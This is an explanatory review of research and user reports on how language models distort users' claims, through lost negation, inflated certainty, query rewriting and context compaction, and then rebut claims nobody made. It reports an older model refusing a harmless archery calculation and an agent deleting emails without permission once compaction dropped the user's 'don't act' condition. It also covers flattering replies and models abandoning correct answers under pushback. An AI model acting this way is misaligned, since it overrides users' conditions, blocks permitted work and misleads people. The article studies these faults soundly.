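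People recognised all 20 arguments for "disagree" as moderate disagreement, but GPT-5.4 read every one as strong disagreement. The 20 arguments for the other moderate stance, "agree", opposed the proposal from the start. One of them begins "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Mild support for a proposal as drastic as abandoning AI is hard to express, so this may be an unusual case. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 reversed "agree" only 7.6 percent of the time.

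Individual readers matched the human majority in 74 percent of their judgements, and GPT-5.4 matched it in 47 percent. The comparison slightly favours the readers, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. It covers only one proposition, so it shows that both steps can fail but not which fails more often in general.

Liu and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 to compare its draft with the assigned stance, and its chosen label with the argument, and to revise the draft or label if it didn't match. This reflection step raised the score to 0.613. Phrasing the instruction as a check by an impartial third party raised it to 0.637, and adding a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 0.775. The researchers didn't test reasoning without the reflection instruction, so the study doesn't show its effect alone. The gain came from the moderate stances, while the score for the neutral stance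 fell.

The score of an older model, GPT-4o mini, changed by no more than 0.02 when the researchers reversed or shuffled the answer options, removed randomness from the reading step or supplied worked examples. The errors therefore don't seem to come from the order of the options or from chance in picking a label.

### Changes in certainty

A restatement can keep the user's side of an argument but change how sure the user sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report lists chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gives the disease as the cause.

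If *c* stands for how certain a text sounds, the change between an original and its rewrite is

*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which *δ* isn't zero. The researchers had no reliable way to measure *c* for a single text, so they had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without knowing which was the original. It did this twice, with the order reversed, and a pair counted as unchanged if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions.

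To check this judge, GPT-5.4 mini, 129 people compared some of the same 240 pairs. They often disagreed with one another, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated better with the average human judgement than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person, but some readers might not notice many of the changes it detected.

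Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They paraphrased both kinds of sentence, rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. These are the percentages of rewrites that changed the certainty:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
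|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The first column is the most relevant to restating a claim, because there is little reason for a plain paraphrase of one sentence to change the meaning. Even so, every model changed the claim's certainty in more than a third of cases.

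Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the science tasks, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally often, and in radiology Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. In the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most tentative sentences, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident ones. The imbalance therefore isn't only because tentative sentences have more room to become certain.

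News style made the changes in certainty worse, particularly for Claude and Gemini, which tended to use openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered". Journalists' own articles about the same findings changed the certainty in only 24 percent of cases. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and weren't asked to rewrite single sentences.

Larger models still had the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. Models commonly raise certainty more often than they lower it, but GPT-5.4 raised it in only 15 percent of cases and lowered it in 31 percent.

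Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase their own output up to five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but changes to radiology sentences kept building up, mainly in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of those sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five.

When the researchers made the models always choose the most probable next token, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, so randomness in word choice doesn't explain these results. Most of the additional changes were towards greater certainty, which means the most probable wording is often the more confident one. Peters and Chin-Yee, by contrast, found that less randomness sharply reduced overgeneralisation in summaries. The two studies measured different faults in different tasks, so neither supports a general rule about which setting is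 safer.

### Changes to essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts, with and without the comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

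The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region where no student's essay had been.

Claude Haiku was supposed to revise the grammar of a student's essay, but it reversed a comparison in the conclusion. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. The model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", keeping the "not" but swapping the two things being compared. Both versions can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks balance exactly. The model also dropped "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that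 America isn't ready, which no longer follows.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that essays shifted a long way even when the models had instructions to make minimal edits. The prompt behind this result was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't ask for minimal edits at all. A model that reworded every sentence would have obeyed it. The instruction to revise for grammar is a better test of light editing, and the shifts there were far smaller:

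| Model, without the expert's comments | "Minimal" prompt | Grammar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |

Adding the expert's comments made the grammar edits larger, but those comments also covered claims and evidence, so the models had mixed instructions. The study is good evidence that a model will change a text a lot when it is allowed to rewrite it. For light edits, it shows that serious errors can happen but not that they are common. Embeddings are also only a rough measure of changes in meaning, because the measured shift can be large when only the style has changed and small when a reversed comparison has ruined the argument.

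The study included an experiment in which 100 people, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini, wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were 69 percent more common among people who had the model write much of the text than among those who wrote without a model. Participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. Still, this change was towards neutrality, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found when they assigned the model a stance.

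### From documents to conversations

Models in these studies changed the meaning of a text even though the original was in the prompt and the task gave them nothing to dispute. A bad restatement can therefore come from rewording alone, without any tendency to disagree with the user.

The error rates for requested paraphrases are a poor guide to how accurately models restate claims in chat. A model asked for a paraphrase has to replace words, while a model responding to an opinion can repeat "often" or "most", which should make its restatements more accurate. But someone who asks for a paraphrase is also asking the model to keep the meaning, and a user who writes "Most jobs don't reward intelligence" hasn't asked for that. The restatement may be only half a sentence that introduces the model's own point, with little reason for it to be exact.

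The kind of text also matters, because research findings and radiology reports use "may" and "suggests" by convention, while people in conversation say "I reckon" or "kind of", or rely on an earlier message to show how sure they are. None of the three studies tested technical substitutions, such as replacing "intelligence" with "IQ".

A simple experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could present a few hundred claims as users' opinions, ask the model what it thinks of each, and compare any restatement in the reply with the original. They could then ask the model to paraphrase the same claims and see whether the error rates match.

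### Products that reword the user's message

Sometimes software rewords a message before the model answers it. Many chat products search the web first, and a model often writes the search query. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) examined this kind of rewriting for 648 finance questions. Rewriting made the search results worse for 35 percent of the questions and better for 19 percent, and the results stayed about the same for the rest. One user asked a personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works, but the rewritten query was about how it works on e-commerce platforms.

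Nearly all the rewrites, including those that improved the results, replaced at least one of the user's words. The results seemed to depend on whether the new words were closer to the vocabulary of the relevant documents or further from it.

Rewording can also change what the user is asking for. *WeFair* (2026), a study of search in a short-video service, gives the example of someone who types "crepe cake" after recently watching videos of people eating. Adding "eating videos" fits the request. The person's older history also includes recipes, but adding "how to make" on that basis would turn the request into a recipe search. Several rewordings aren't necessarily safer than one. According to *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026), extra versions of a query initially help a search system find relevant documents, but too many pull the results away from what the user meant.

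A model that reads the user correctly could still rebut the wrong claim if it searches with a bad query. In the earlier example of rent control in small towns, the query "does rent control work" would probably return results mostly about large cities. It is unknown how often this happens, because these studies measured search results and not the replies that follow.

Rewording also happens in long conversations. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in at once, many products replace the earlier messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how this affects conditions set by users, such as "don't act until I tell you to". In one experiment, a model had to suggest emails for deletion under that condition. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted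 emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the condition.

In a larger test with 15 conditions, the summaries kept only 17 percent of them on average. GPT-5.4 mini did best, but its results ranged from 98 percent in one setting to under 7 percent in ordinary chat. The researchers built the long chats by joining about 128 unrelated conversations, which may have made a condition from the first one look irrelevant. Summaries of shorter text kept many more conditions, about 90 percent in one dataset when the text was a tenth as long.

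Summaries seem to lose conditions far more often than they reverse them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked 269 conditions from coding sessions against the summaries that replaced the original messages, and only three summaries contradicted a condition.

A user's definition works much like these conditions. It affects how the model should interpret everything after it, even though it isn't the subject of the conversation. If a user explains that by "intelligence" they mean good judgement, and the summary leaves this out, the model has only the word's usual meaning to use. Wang and colleagues didn't test definitions, so this is an inference from similar cases.

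### What would count as evidence for a cause

The best evidence for a cause would be an experiment that changed only that cause and counted the errors in restatements of users' claims. No such experiment exists for any of the causes that researchers have proposed. Liu and colleagues call their conclusions descriptive, and Belem and colleagues test a few explanations without settling on one. The evidence for a cause is stronger when someone has manipulated that cause and when the task is closer to restating a claim. The causes can also work together.

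### Familiar claims and readings

A model may change what the user wrote into something similar that appeared more often in its training data. The evidence for this is moderately strong for negation. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are confident in it. They also compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B when it handled negation correctly and when it failed. The "not" weakened retrieval of the familiar answer in both cases, but less when the model failed. One component's attention to the key words fell from 36 to 9 percent in successes, but only from 38 to 17 percent in failures.

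The researchers then took cases in which the model had ignored the "not" and doubled the word's effect on a selected group of neurons. The model stopped repeating the original answer in about 41 percent of these cases. This is causal evidence, though it comes from questions with one-word answers.

The errors that Wu and Xiao found with redefined common words also fit this explanation, as does the finding in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) that reasoning models sometimes replace an unusual problem with a standard one. Given a simple card-guessing puzzle, the models assumed a more complicated version with two cards. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a class of model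 errors that disappear when the question is reworded.

The evidence on why models change a claim's certainty is weak. Belem and colleagues suggest that models changed scientific findings more than radiology sentences because they had seen similar general claims in training, whereas a sentence about one patient's chest was new to them. But when the researchers measured how far each model agreed with a finding, agreement was almost unrelated to whether the model raised or lowered the certainty. This result counts more against belief as the cause than against familiarity, because a model may have seen similar wording in training without agreeing with the claim.

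### Compression

Words such as "not", "most" and "may" are short and don't name the subject, so a shortened text can lose them and still seem to be about the right thing. There is strong evidence of this in summaries of long conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that these summaries focus on goals, progress and next steps, which leaves little room for conditions. Retention also fell as the conversations got longer while the summaries stayed about the same length. The research summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied lost limits in a similar way.

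Chat models often shorten a claim when they restate it, though a single sentence can be restated without shortening. In the intelligence example, the user's two sentences have 19 words, while "IQ doesn't predict job performance" has five. Shortening could explain why "most" and "some" disappeared, but not why "intelligence" became "IQ". Belem and colleagues compared rewrites of similar length and found that length didn't fully explain the changes in certainty.

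### Attention to negation words

Models may misread negation because they give too little attention to words like "not". Attention here means the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. Barreto and Jana added up the attention that models gave to the last negation word in a prompt. Within each of five model families, the versions with higher totals were generally more accurate on statements with negations.

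This is weak evidence. Each family had only three models, and the researchers call the result exploratory. The total also adds up every layer and attention component, so it tends to grow with model size whether or not the model makes better use of the "not".

Their own experiments with prompts also count against a simple link between attention to negation and accuracy. Telling Qwen2.5 14B to look out for negation words raised its attention score from 621 to 830, but accuracy fell from 66.9 to 66.3 percent. A different warning lowered the score to 593 and raised accuracy to 68.6 percent. Yoon and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that most of a negation's effect passes through other words before it reaches the answer. What the model does with the "not" afterwards may therefore matter more than how much attention the word gets.

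The only evidence on stance is a suggestive observation. Liu and colleagues read through the arguments by hand and noticed that models sometimes made mistakes when both the proposition and the stance were negative, and that arguments about propositions with words like "ban" often took the wrong side. Someone who disagrees with a ban is in favour of allowing something, and a model has to keep track of both the disagreement and the ban.

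### Training that rewards confidence

If human raters or reward models score confident prose higher during post-training, a model could learn to drop "may" and "perhaps" from everything it writes, even when it restates other people's claims.

The first half of this argument has good support. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how reward models treat expressions of doubt. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the direct answer to the one that expressed doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Belem and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a preference for phrases expressing certainty appeared only after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

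The second half remains untested, because all this work concerns a model's own answers to questions. A model could state its own answers boldly and still report other people's doubts accurately. Differences between models are also hard to explain, because developers use some form of preference training for nearly all chat models. Llama 3.3 70B more often lowered the certainty of radiology sentences, while GPT-5.4 more often lowered that of news findings. If ratings are responsible, their effect must depend on training details that differ between developers.

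One test is to give the same sentences to a model before and after post-training and see whether post-training introduces the tilt. Genre could also explain it. Science journalism favours bold statements and radiology has careful conventions for expressing doubt, so a model could have learned both habits in pre-training, before anyone rated its replies.

### Early restatements that later text builds on

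Each new token depends on both the user's message and the reply so far, so an early misstatement such as "You claim IQ doesn't predict job performance" can affect the rest of the reply.

Kim and colleagues, who use the Moses example, cite research on this "snowballing", in which models elaborate on a false premise instead of going back to correct it. Something similar happened in the repeated paraphrases of radiology sentences, where each version became the source for the next and the added certainty accumulated. The danger is smaller in an ordinary chat, because the user's original message usually remains in the prompt. After compaction, that message is gone and the model can no longer check its version against it.

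Restating the lost condition helped only partly. When Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" after compaction, the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 percent. The summary had already described the task as deleting emails, and that description remained in the prompt beside the user's correction.

GPT-5.4's stance score improved with reflection and reasoning, which also fits this explanation because both let the model revise before it answers. They could equally have helped it read the claim more carefully initially. There is moderate evidence that early errors persist, but nobody has tested this with restated opinions. A researcher could do so by writing the opening of the model's reply, restating the claim accurately in half of the trials and distorting it in the rest, and then checking which claim the rest of the reply addresses. Even a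 clear result would explain only why a distortion persists and would leave its original cause unexplained.

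## How the reworded claim comes to be argued against

A faulty restatement can lead a model to rebut a claim the user didn't make. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics sometimes help people with colds, because some of them have picked up a bacterial infection as well." The model replies, "It's a common belief that antibiotics cure colds, but viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses." The medical facts in the reply are correct, but they don't contradict what the user wrote, since the user only credits antibiotics with treating the bacteria.

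The sequence in this constructed example probably runs like this:

1. The model drops "sometimes" and the reason, which leaves "antibiotics help with colds".
2. That shorter claim looks like a well-known misconception, although the user's full sentence doesn't.
3. The misconception has a standard correction, which appears many times in the training data. Once a reply opens with "It's a common belief that", the correction is a very likely continuation.
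4. The correction is true, so a fact-check of the reply finds nothing wrong.

Probabilities give a more exact description of the mistake. Let *O* be the original claim, *R* the restatement and *E* the evidence in the rebuttal. The rebuttal is misdirected when

*P*(*R* | *E*) is far below *P*(*R*), but *P*(*O* | *E*) is about the same as *P*(*O*)

Learning that antibiotics don't work on viruses should make someone much less confident that antibiotics cure colds, but it shouldn't lower their confidence in the user's claim. Real cases are often less clear-cut, because the same evidence can count heavily against the restatement and slightly against the user's claim, as studies of IQ and job performance might.

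The available evidence on this sequence consists of published transcripts, users' complaints, statements by developers and experiments on related problems.

### What counts as a straw man

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two forms of the straw man in 2006. The reply about antibiotics is an example of the representational form, which distorts the view it refutes. In the selection form, also known as the weak man, the speaker picks a weak version that someone actually holds, refutes it, and treats the whole view as refuted.

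A model could produce a weak man without misquoting anyone. Suppose a user gives three reasons for a higher minimum wage, two of them strong, and the model answers only the weak one. Its restatement of that reason may pass the situation test, but the model is wrong to treat the user's whole case as answered. A reader therefore has to check which reasons the reply left out as well as how it worded the one it chose.

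Aikin and John Casey later described a "hollow man", an invented view that the speaker attributes to nobody in particular. Phrases like "It's tempting to think that ..." make it easy to introduce one. The user can't point to a misquotation, because the reply doesn't identify who finds the view tempting.

These definitions compare what one side said with what the other side refuted, so a straw man doesn't require an intention to deceive. Someone who mishears a claim over the phone and refutes the misheard version leaves the real claim unanswered, just as a dishonest debater does. Intent affects how much blame the speaker deserves, and some people may prefer to keep the word "fallacy" for deliberate tricks. But a user can identify a straw man in a model's reply without deciding whether models have intentions.

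The model argues against a reworded claim only if it presents its point as an objection. If it had replied "Yes, though antibiotics won't do anything to the cold virus itself", it would have added a caveat the user may not have needed, but it wouldn't have refuted a claim the user didn't make.

### Transcripts

In July 2026, the blogger Dennis Kennedy posted the end of a long chat session that had gone badly, including a response in which the model acknowledged a "loss of fidelity". When he asked what could be learned from it, the model's response listed several warning signs. An assistant might change the user's wording without saying so, broaden the claim, qualify it before examining it, or answer a stronger claim than the user made. The response added that the model should represent a user's position accurately before analysing it.

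Kennedy says the model kept doing these things while it described them. His main example is its sentence "I don't think the lesson is 'never use AI'", because he had never implied that it was. He also disliked the model's mention of requests to "endorse a falsehood".

These examples are milder than the faults on the model's list. The model rejected "never use AI" without saying that Kennedy believed it, so this is closer to a hollow man than to a misquotation. Kennedy had also asked what there was to learn "other than despair", which a reader could take as a hint that he was ready to give up on AI. The model had also said that he was *not* asking it to endorse a falsehood. The more serious misreadings apparently came earlier, over dozens of exchanges, but Kennedy published only his last two prompts and their replies, so his readers can't check.

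The model's explanation is not evidence of the cause. A model usually has to construct such an explanation from the conversation so far, and Kennedy had been spelling out a diagnosis in this one. The reply also praises him for identifying the problem precisely, so it may be partly flattery. If he had accused the model of rushing, the model might have given that as the cause instead.

A dispute about logic from the same month has a clearer standard of correctness. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026) describes an exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about an argument of the form "*P* or *Q*; not *P*; therefore *Q*". Logicians call an argument sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. ChatGPT confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had independently shown them to be true.

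That confusion makes a claim of soundness seem stronger than it is. A premise can be true even if nobody has proved it, so a model that correctly points out missing proof hasn't shown that the argument is unsound. When the user repeatedly asked whether the argument was sound, ChatGPT went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes without receiving any new relevant information.

### Complaints from users

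In spring 2026, several people complained on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT disputed things they hadn't said. The most detailed complaint, *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, describes using qualifiers such as "some people may" and "in certain cases", then getting replies such as "that does not apply to everyone". Such a reply makes sense as an objection only if the user had made a claim about everyone, so the model was correcting the user with a qualification the user had already made.

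The author also describes telling the model that someone had explained their own motive. The model replied that there could be other reasons. That is compatible with what the author reported, but would be an objection to the stronger claim "This was the only reason".

The same person repeated the complaint in *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a long thread about the faults of newer models, where others said they had noticed the same thing. Another contributor had called a public figure "a shit human being" in passing to GPT-5.2, which reportedly replied that it couldn't support this because there was no confirmed criminal conviction. The reply treats a casual insult as a legal accusation, which is the same kind of error as replacing an everyday word with a formal measure. *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT* complains that after an update on 28 May the model "puts words into your mouth".

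These posts mostly describe replies instead of reproducing them, and satisfied users rarely start threads. Some users may also experience any disagreement as a misreading. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. The user who complained about GPT-5.3 Instant insists that they welcome disagreement if it addresses their actual claim. That may well be sincere, but readers would need the original messages to judge whether the disputed replies failed to address it.

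People in the thread also disagreed about the cause. The original poster said the model fails to recognise what users mean. Another user argued that the model often understands a carefully limited claim but adds an objection anyway, because it balances opinions by default.

Two observations from the thread fit the second explanation better. According to the original poster, GPT-5.3 Instant usually argued with a viewpoint but became friendly when asked for advice. The user who had insulted the public figure found that GPT-5.2 could object to an entirely different part of the same message when it regenerated a reply. If a misread phrase had caused the first objection, we might expect the second reply to repeat the misreading or raise no objection. Neither observation comes from a controlled test, but researchers could easily test the first by presenting the same claim as an opinion and as a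 question, then checking whether replies to the question keep "some" more often.

### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI acknowledged a related problem shortly before most of these complaints. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its 3 March announcement of that model, describes the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, as sometimes "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company promised fewer needless refusals, caveats and preambles.

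In one of its examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by reassuring them that "you're not broken, and it's not just you". The user never said they were broken, so the model is denying a belief it introduced itself.

OpenAI presents the reply from GPT-5.3 Instant as an improvement because it leaves out that sentence. But the new reply also opens by saying that when people struggle with dating, the cause usually isn't "something wrong with them". A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the reply ends by ruling out "a personal failure". This reassurance is softer, but it still addresses a worry that the user didn't express.

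In another example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant takes this as a possible attempt to hit a real target and explains at length what it won't do, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow and the arrow. The older model read a more dangerous purpose into the request and replied to that. This had a similar effect to a straw man, although it wasn't one because the user had made no claim.

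The announcement doesn't mention misstated claims, but it reports fewer hallucinations, including a 26.8 percent reduction in areas such as medicine and law when the model can search the web. An accurate correction of something the user never said could pass a test for factual errors, so this figure doesn't show whether the model reads claims better. The contributor who complained about the insult found GPT-5.3 less contrarian than GPT-5.2, although other users thought it still argued too much.

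### Whether training against flattery contributes

Developers have had good reason to make their models less agreeable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

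The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. It later said it was adding such a test.

Later models were less agreeable by OpenAI's own measurements, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In tests designed to provoke excessive agreement, the share of overly agreeable replies fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent for GPT-5.

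A developer who penalises agreement could accidentally encourage straw men. Suppose a reward model gives low scores to replies that simply agree, but can't reliably detect whether an objection fits what the user said. Replies that object will then tend to score higher than those that don't. A true and carefully limited claim leaves little to object to, but a stronger version would leave more, so rewarding objections could also lead the chat model to overstate the user's claim. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

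There is better evidence that training against flattery can make a model reject good corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered incorrectly, added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure, and counted how often the model accepted the answer. They also tested how often models stayed truthful when a user's question contained an error.

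The table shows results for two small models, both now old. One method only asks the model to think step by step, and another fine-tunes the model on examples of disagreeing with false claims. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. SMART, the researchers' own method, also rewards each step of reasoning that makes the model more certain of the correct answer.

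| Method | Mistral 7B: truthful when the user is wrong | Mistral 7B: accepts a valid correction | Qwen2.5 7B: truthful when the user is wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: accepts a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against flattery | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

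The fine-tuned models accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections, and a third model, LLaMA2 7B, accepted 35.2 percent. Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the untreated models, so the exact effect of the fine-tuning is unknown. The step-by-step prompt is the closest comparison because it involves no training, and it led to much higher acceptance. SMART did well on both measures, so a model can resist false claims and still accept valid corrections.

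Newer models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer attributed either to the user or to a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

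Instructions that warned the models against deferring to users had the same side effect of making them less likely to follow the reliable source, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the four models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in following the reliable source had a correlation of 0.87.

To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers removed the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported deference to users in Llama 3.1 8B. The model then deferred less to users, but it also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. Qwen2.5 7B responded similarly. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections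 therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism.

These experiments measure whether a model accepts an answer, so they don't show whether it read the claim correctly. A model that rejects "I think it's B, but I'm not sure" may have misread the message as "It's definitely B", or it may have interpreted the message correctly, including the doubt, and still kept its own answer.

One result counts slightly against the idea that less deference leads to worse reading. The researchers gave the models with missing weights a task in which arbitrary words stood for categories, and the models had to work out each word's meaning from examples in the prompt. Removing the weights had made the models less likely to accept a suggested answer, but they picked up the unfamiliar meanings about as well as before. However, this task is very different from noticing "some" in an opinion.

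A direct test would compare how a model restates the same opinions with and without training against flattery. If the trained version misstated more claims only when it disagreed with the user, the likely cause would be its tendency to object. If it misstated more claims in every kind of reply, the training would seem to have made it worse at reading claims in general.

### When models should object and don't

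Making models less argumentative would not solve the problem in general, because they often fail to dispute statements that really are false. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. So a user who objects to a misreading might get the model to withdraw a correct statement along with it.

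*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how clearly models object to false claims. The researchers turned exam questions into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, the statement was part of a student's request for search terms or a professor's request for papers.

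Most of the models were less likely to object when the user was looking for information than when the user asked whether the statement was true. So they could often recognise the error without mentioning it. In response to requests for information, 65.3 percent of replies contained some pushback, but typically less than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The others used softer wording, such as calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4 percent of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually starting with the agreement.

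To see whether readers noticed, the researchers asked 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers marked the false statement as inaccurate in only 46.7 percent of cases after explicit refutation, compared with 28.7 percent after indirect pushback. The figures for German speakers were almost the same. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect.

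The length of the replies probably didn't help. They averaged nearly 47 lines, of which two or three contained any pushback. The participants were paid to read them, so real students might read less carefully.

The forum complaint about "pleasantly worded contradiction" and *Pushback in a Haystack* describe much the same style, in which the model agrees first and then objects vaguely. This style can hide a correction the user needs, or make an unnecessary one look like a considered judgement. A blunter style would make the needed correction clear and the unnecessary one more obvious, but it wouldn't make the model more accurate about whether the user is right.

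The researchers also tried to increase pushback by making replies begin with "Wait a minute". This worked for many models, and in English some objected to false statements as often as they did when the user asked directly whether a statement was true. But part of the increase came with false positives, in which a model objects although nothing is wrong. Conversely, an instruction to object less could let more false statements pass.

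### When the user did imply the disputed claim

Sometimes the model disputes something that the user actually said or suggested. *ChatGPT Pedantacy Problems* (30 May 2026) includes both the prompt and the reply from one such case. The user wrote that Qwen 3 models with fewer than four billion parameters were notoriously unstable, and that one small Qwen model had just repeated the user's message character for character. ChatGPT warned against "jumping" from one model's strange behaviour to the general claim. The user felt this "implies that I am wrong".

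The user had made the general claim, so ChatGPT was entitled to question it. But it also attributed reasoning to the user that isn't in the prompt. The user began with the models' reputation and gave the incident as the latest example, while ChatGPT treated the incident as the user's only evidence. Its objection works only if the user had no other evidence, and it could have asked whether there was any. ChatGPT also largely agreed with the user in the end, since it wrote that it would be "more surprised" if such a small model had coped.

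A user's argument can depend on a stronger claim than the one they state. Suppose someone writes, "Antibiotics sometimes help people with colds, so my doctor should have given me some." The first half is true, but the conclusion holds only if antibiotics would probably have helped this patient. A model can fairly dispute that stronger claim if it explains why the argument depends on it, for example by saying, "That follows only if you had a bacterial infection too."

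Users can also imply claims by asking questions. Someone who asks "Why do antibiotics cure colds so quickly?" assumes that they do without asserting it, and a good reply should correct the assumption. If a user has spent ten messages arguing that all landlords are crooks and then writes "Some landlords overcharge", the model may also reasonably answer the broader view, as long as it makes clear that it is referring to the earlier messages.

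People also dispute who said what. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, the user who blamed default balancing argued that the goal shouldn't be to eliminate disagreement from the model. Someone else accused that user of answering a worse version of the original complaint. The accusation had some merit, because the original poster had written, "I am not asking the model to avoid disagreement or correction." The accused user replied that the accusation was itself a misreading, and that they had meant to add nuance to a complaint they agreed with.

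## What users can do

Users can word a claim to leave less to misread, and check the model's restatement before arguing with its reply. Most of the evidence for these habits comes from tasks with a definite right answer, such as maths and coding, so it is better evidence of what confuses models than of what works in an argument.

### Wording the claim

| Habit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim positively | "I don't think the library should stay closed on Sundays" | "I think the library should open on Sundays" |
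| Put "not" next to what it denies | "The council didn't close the pool to save money" | "The council closed the pool, but not to save money" |
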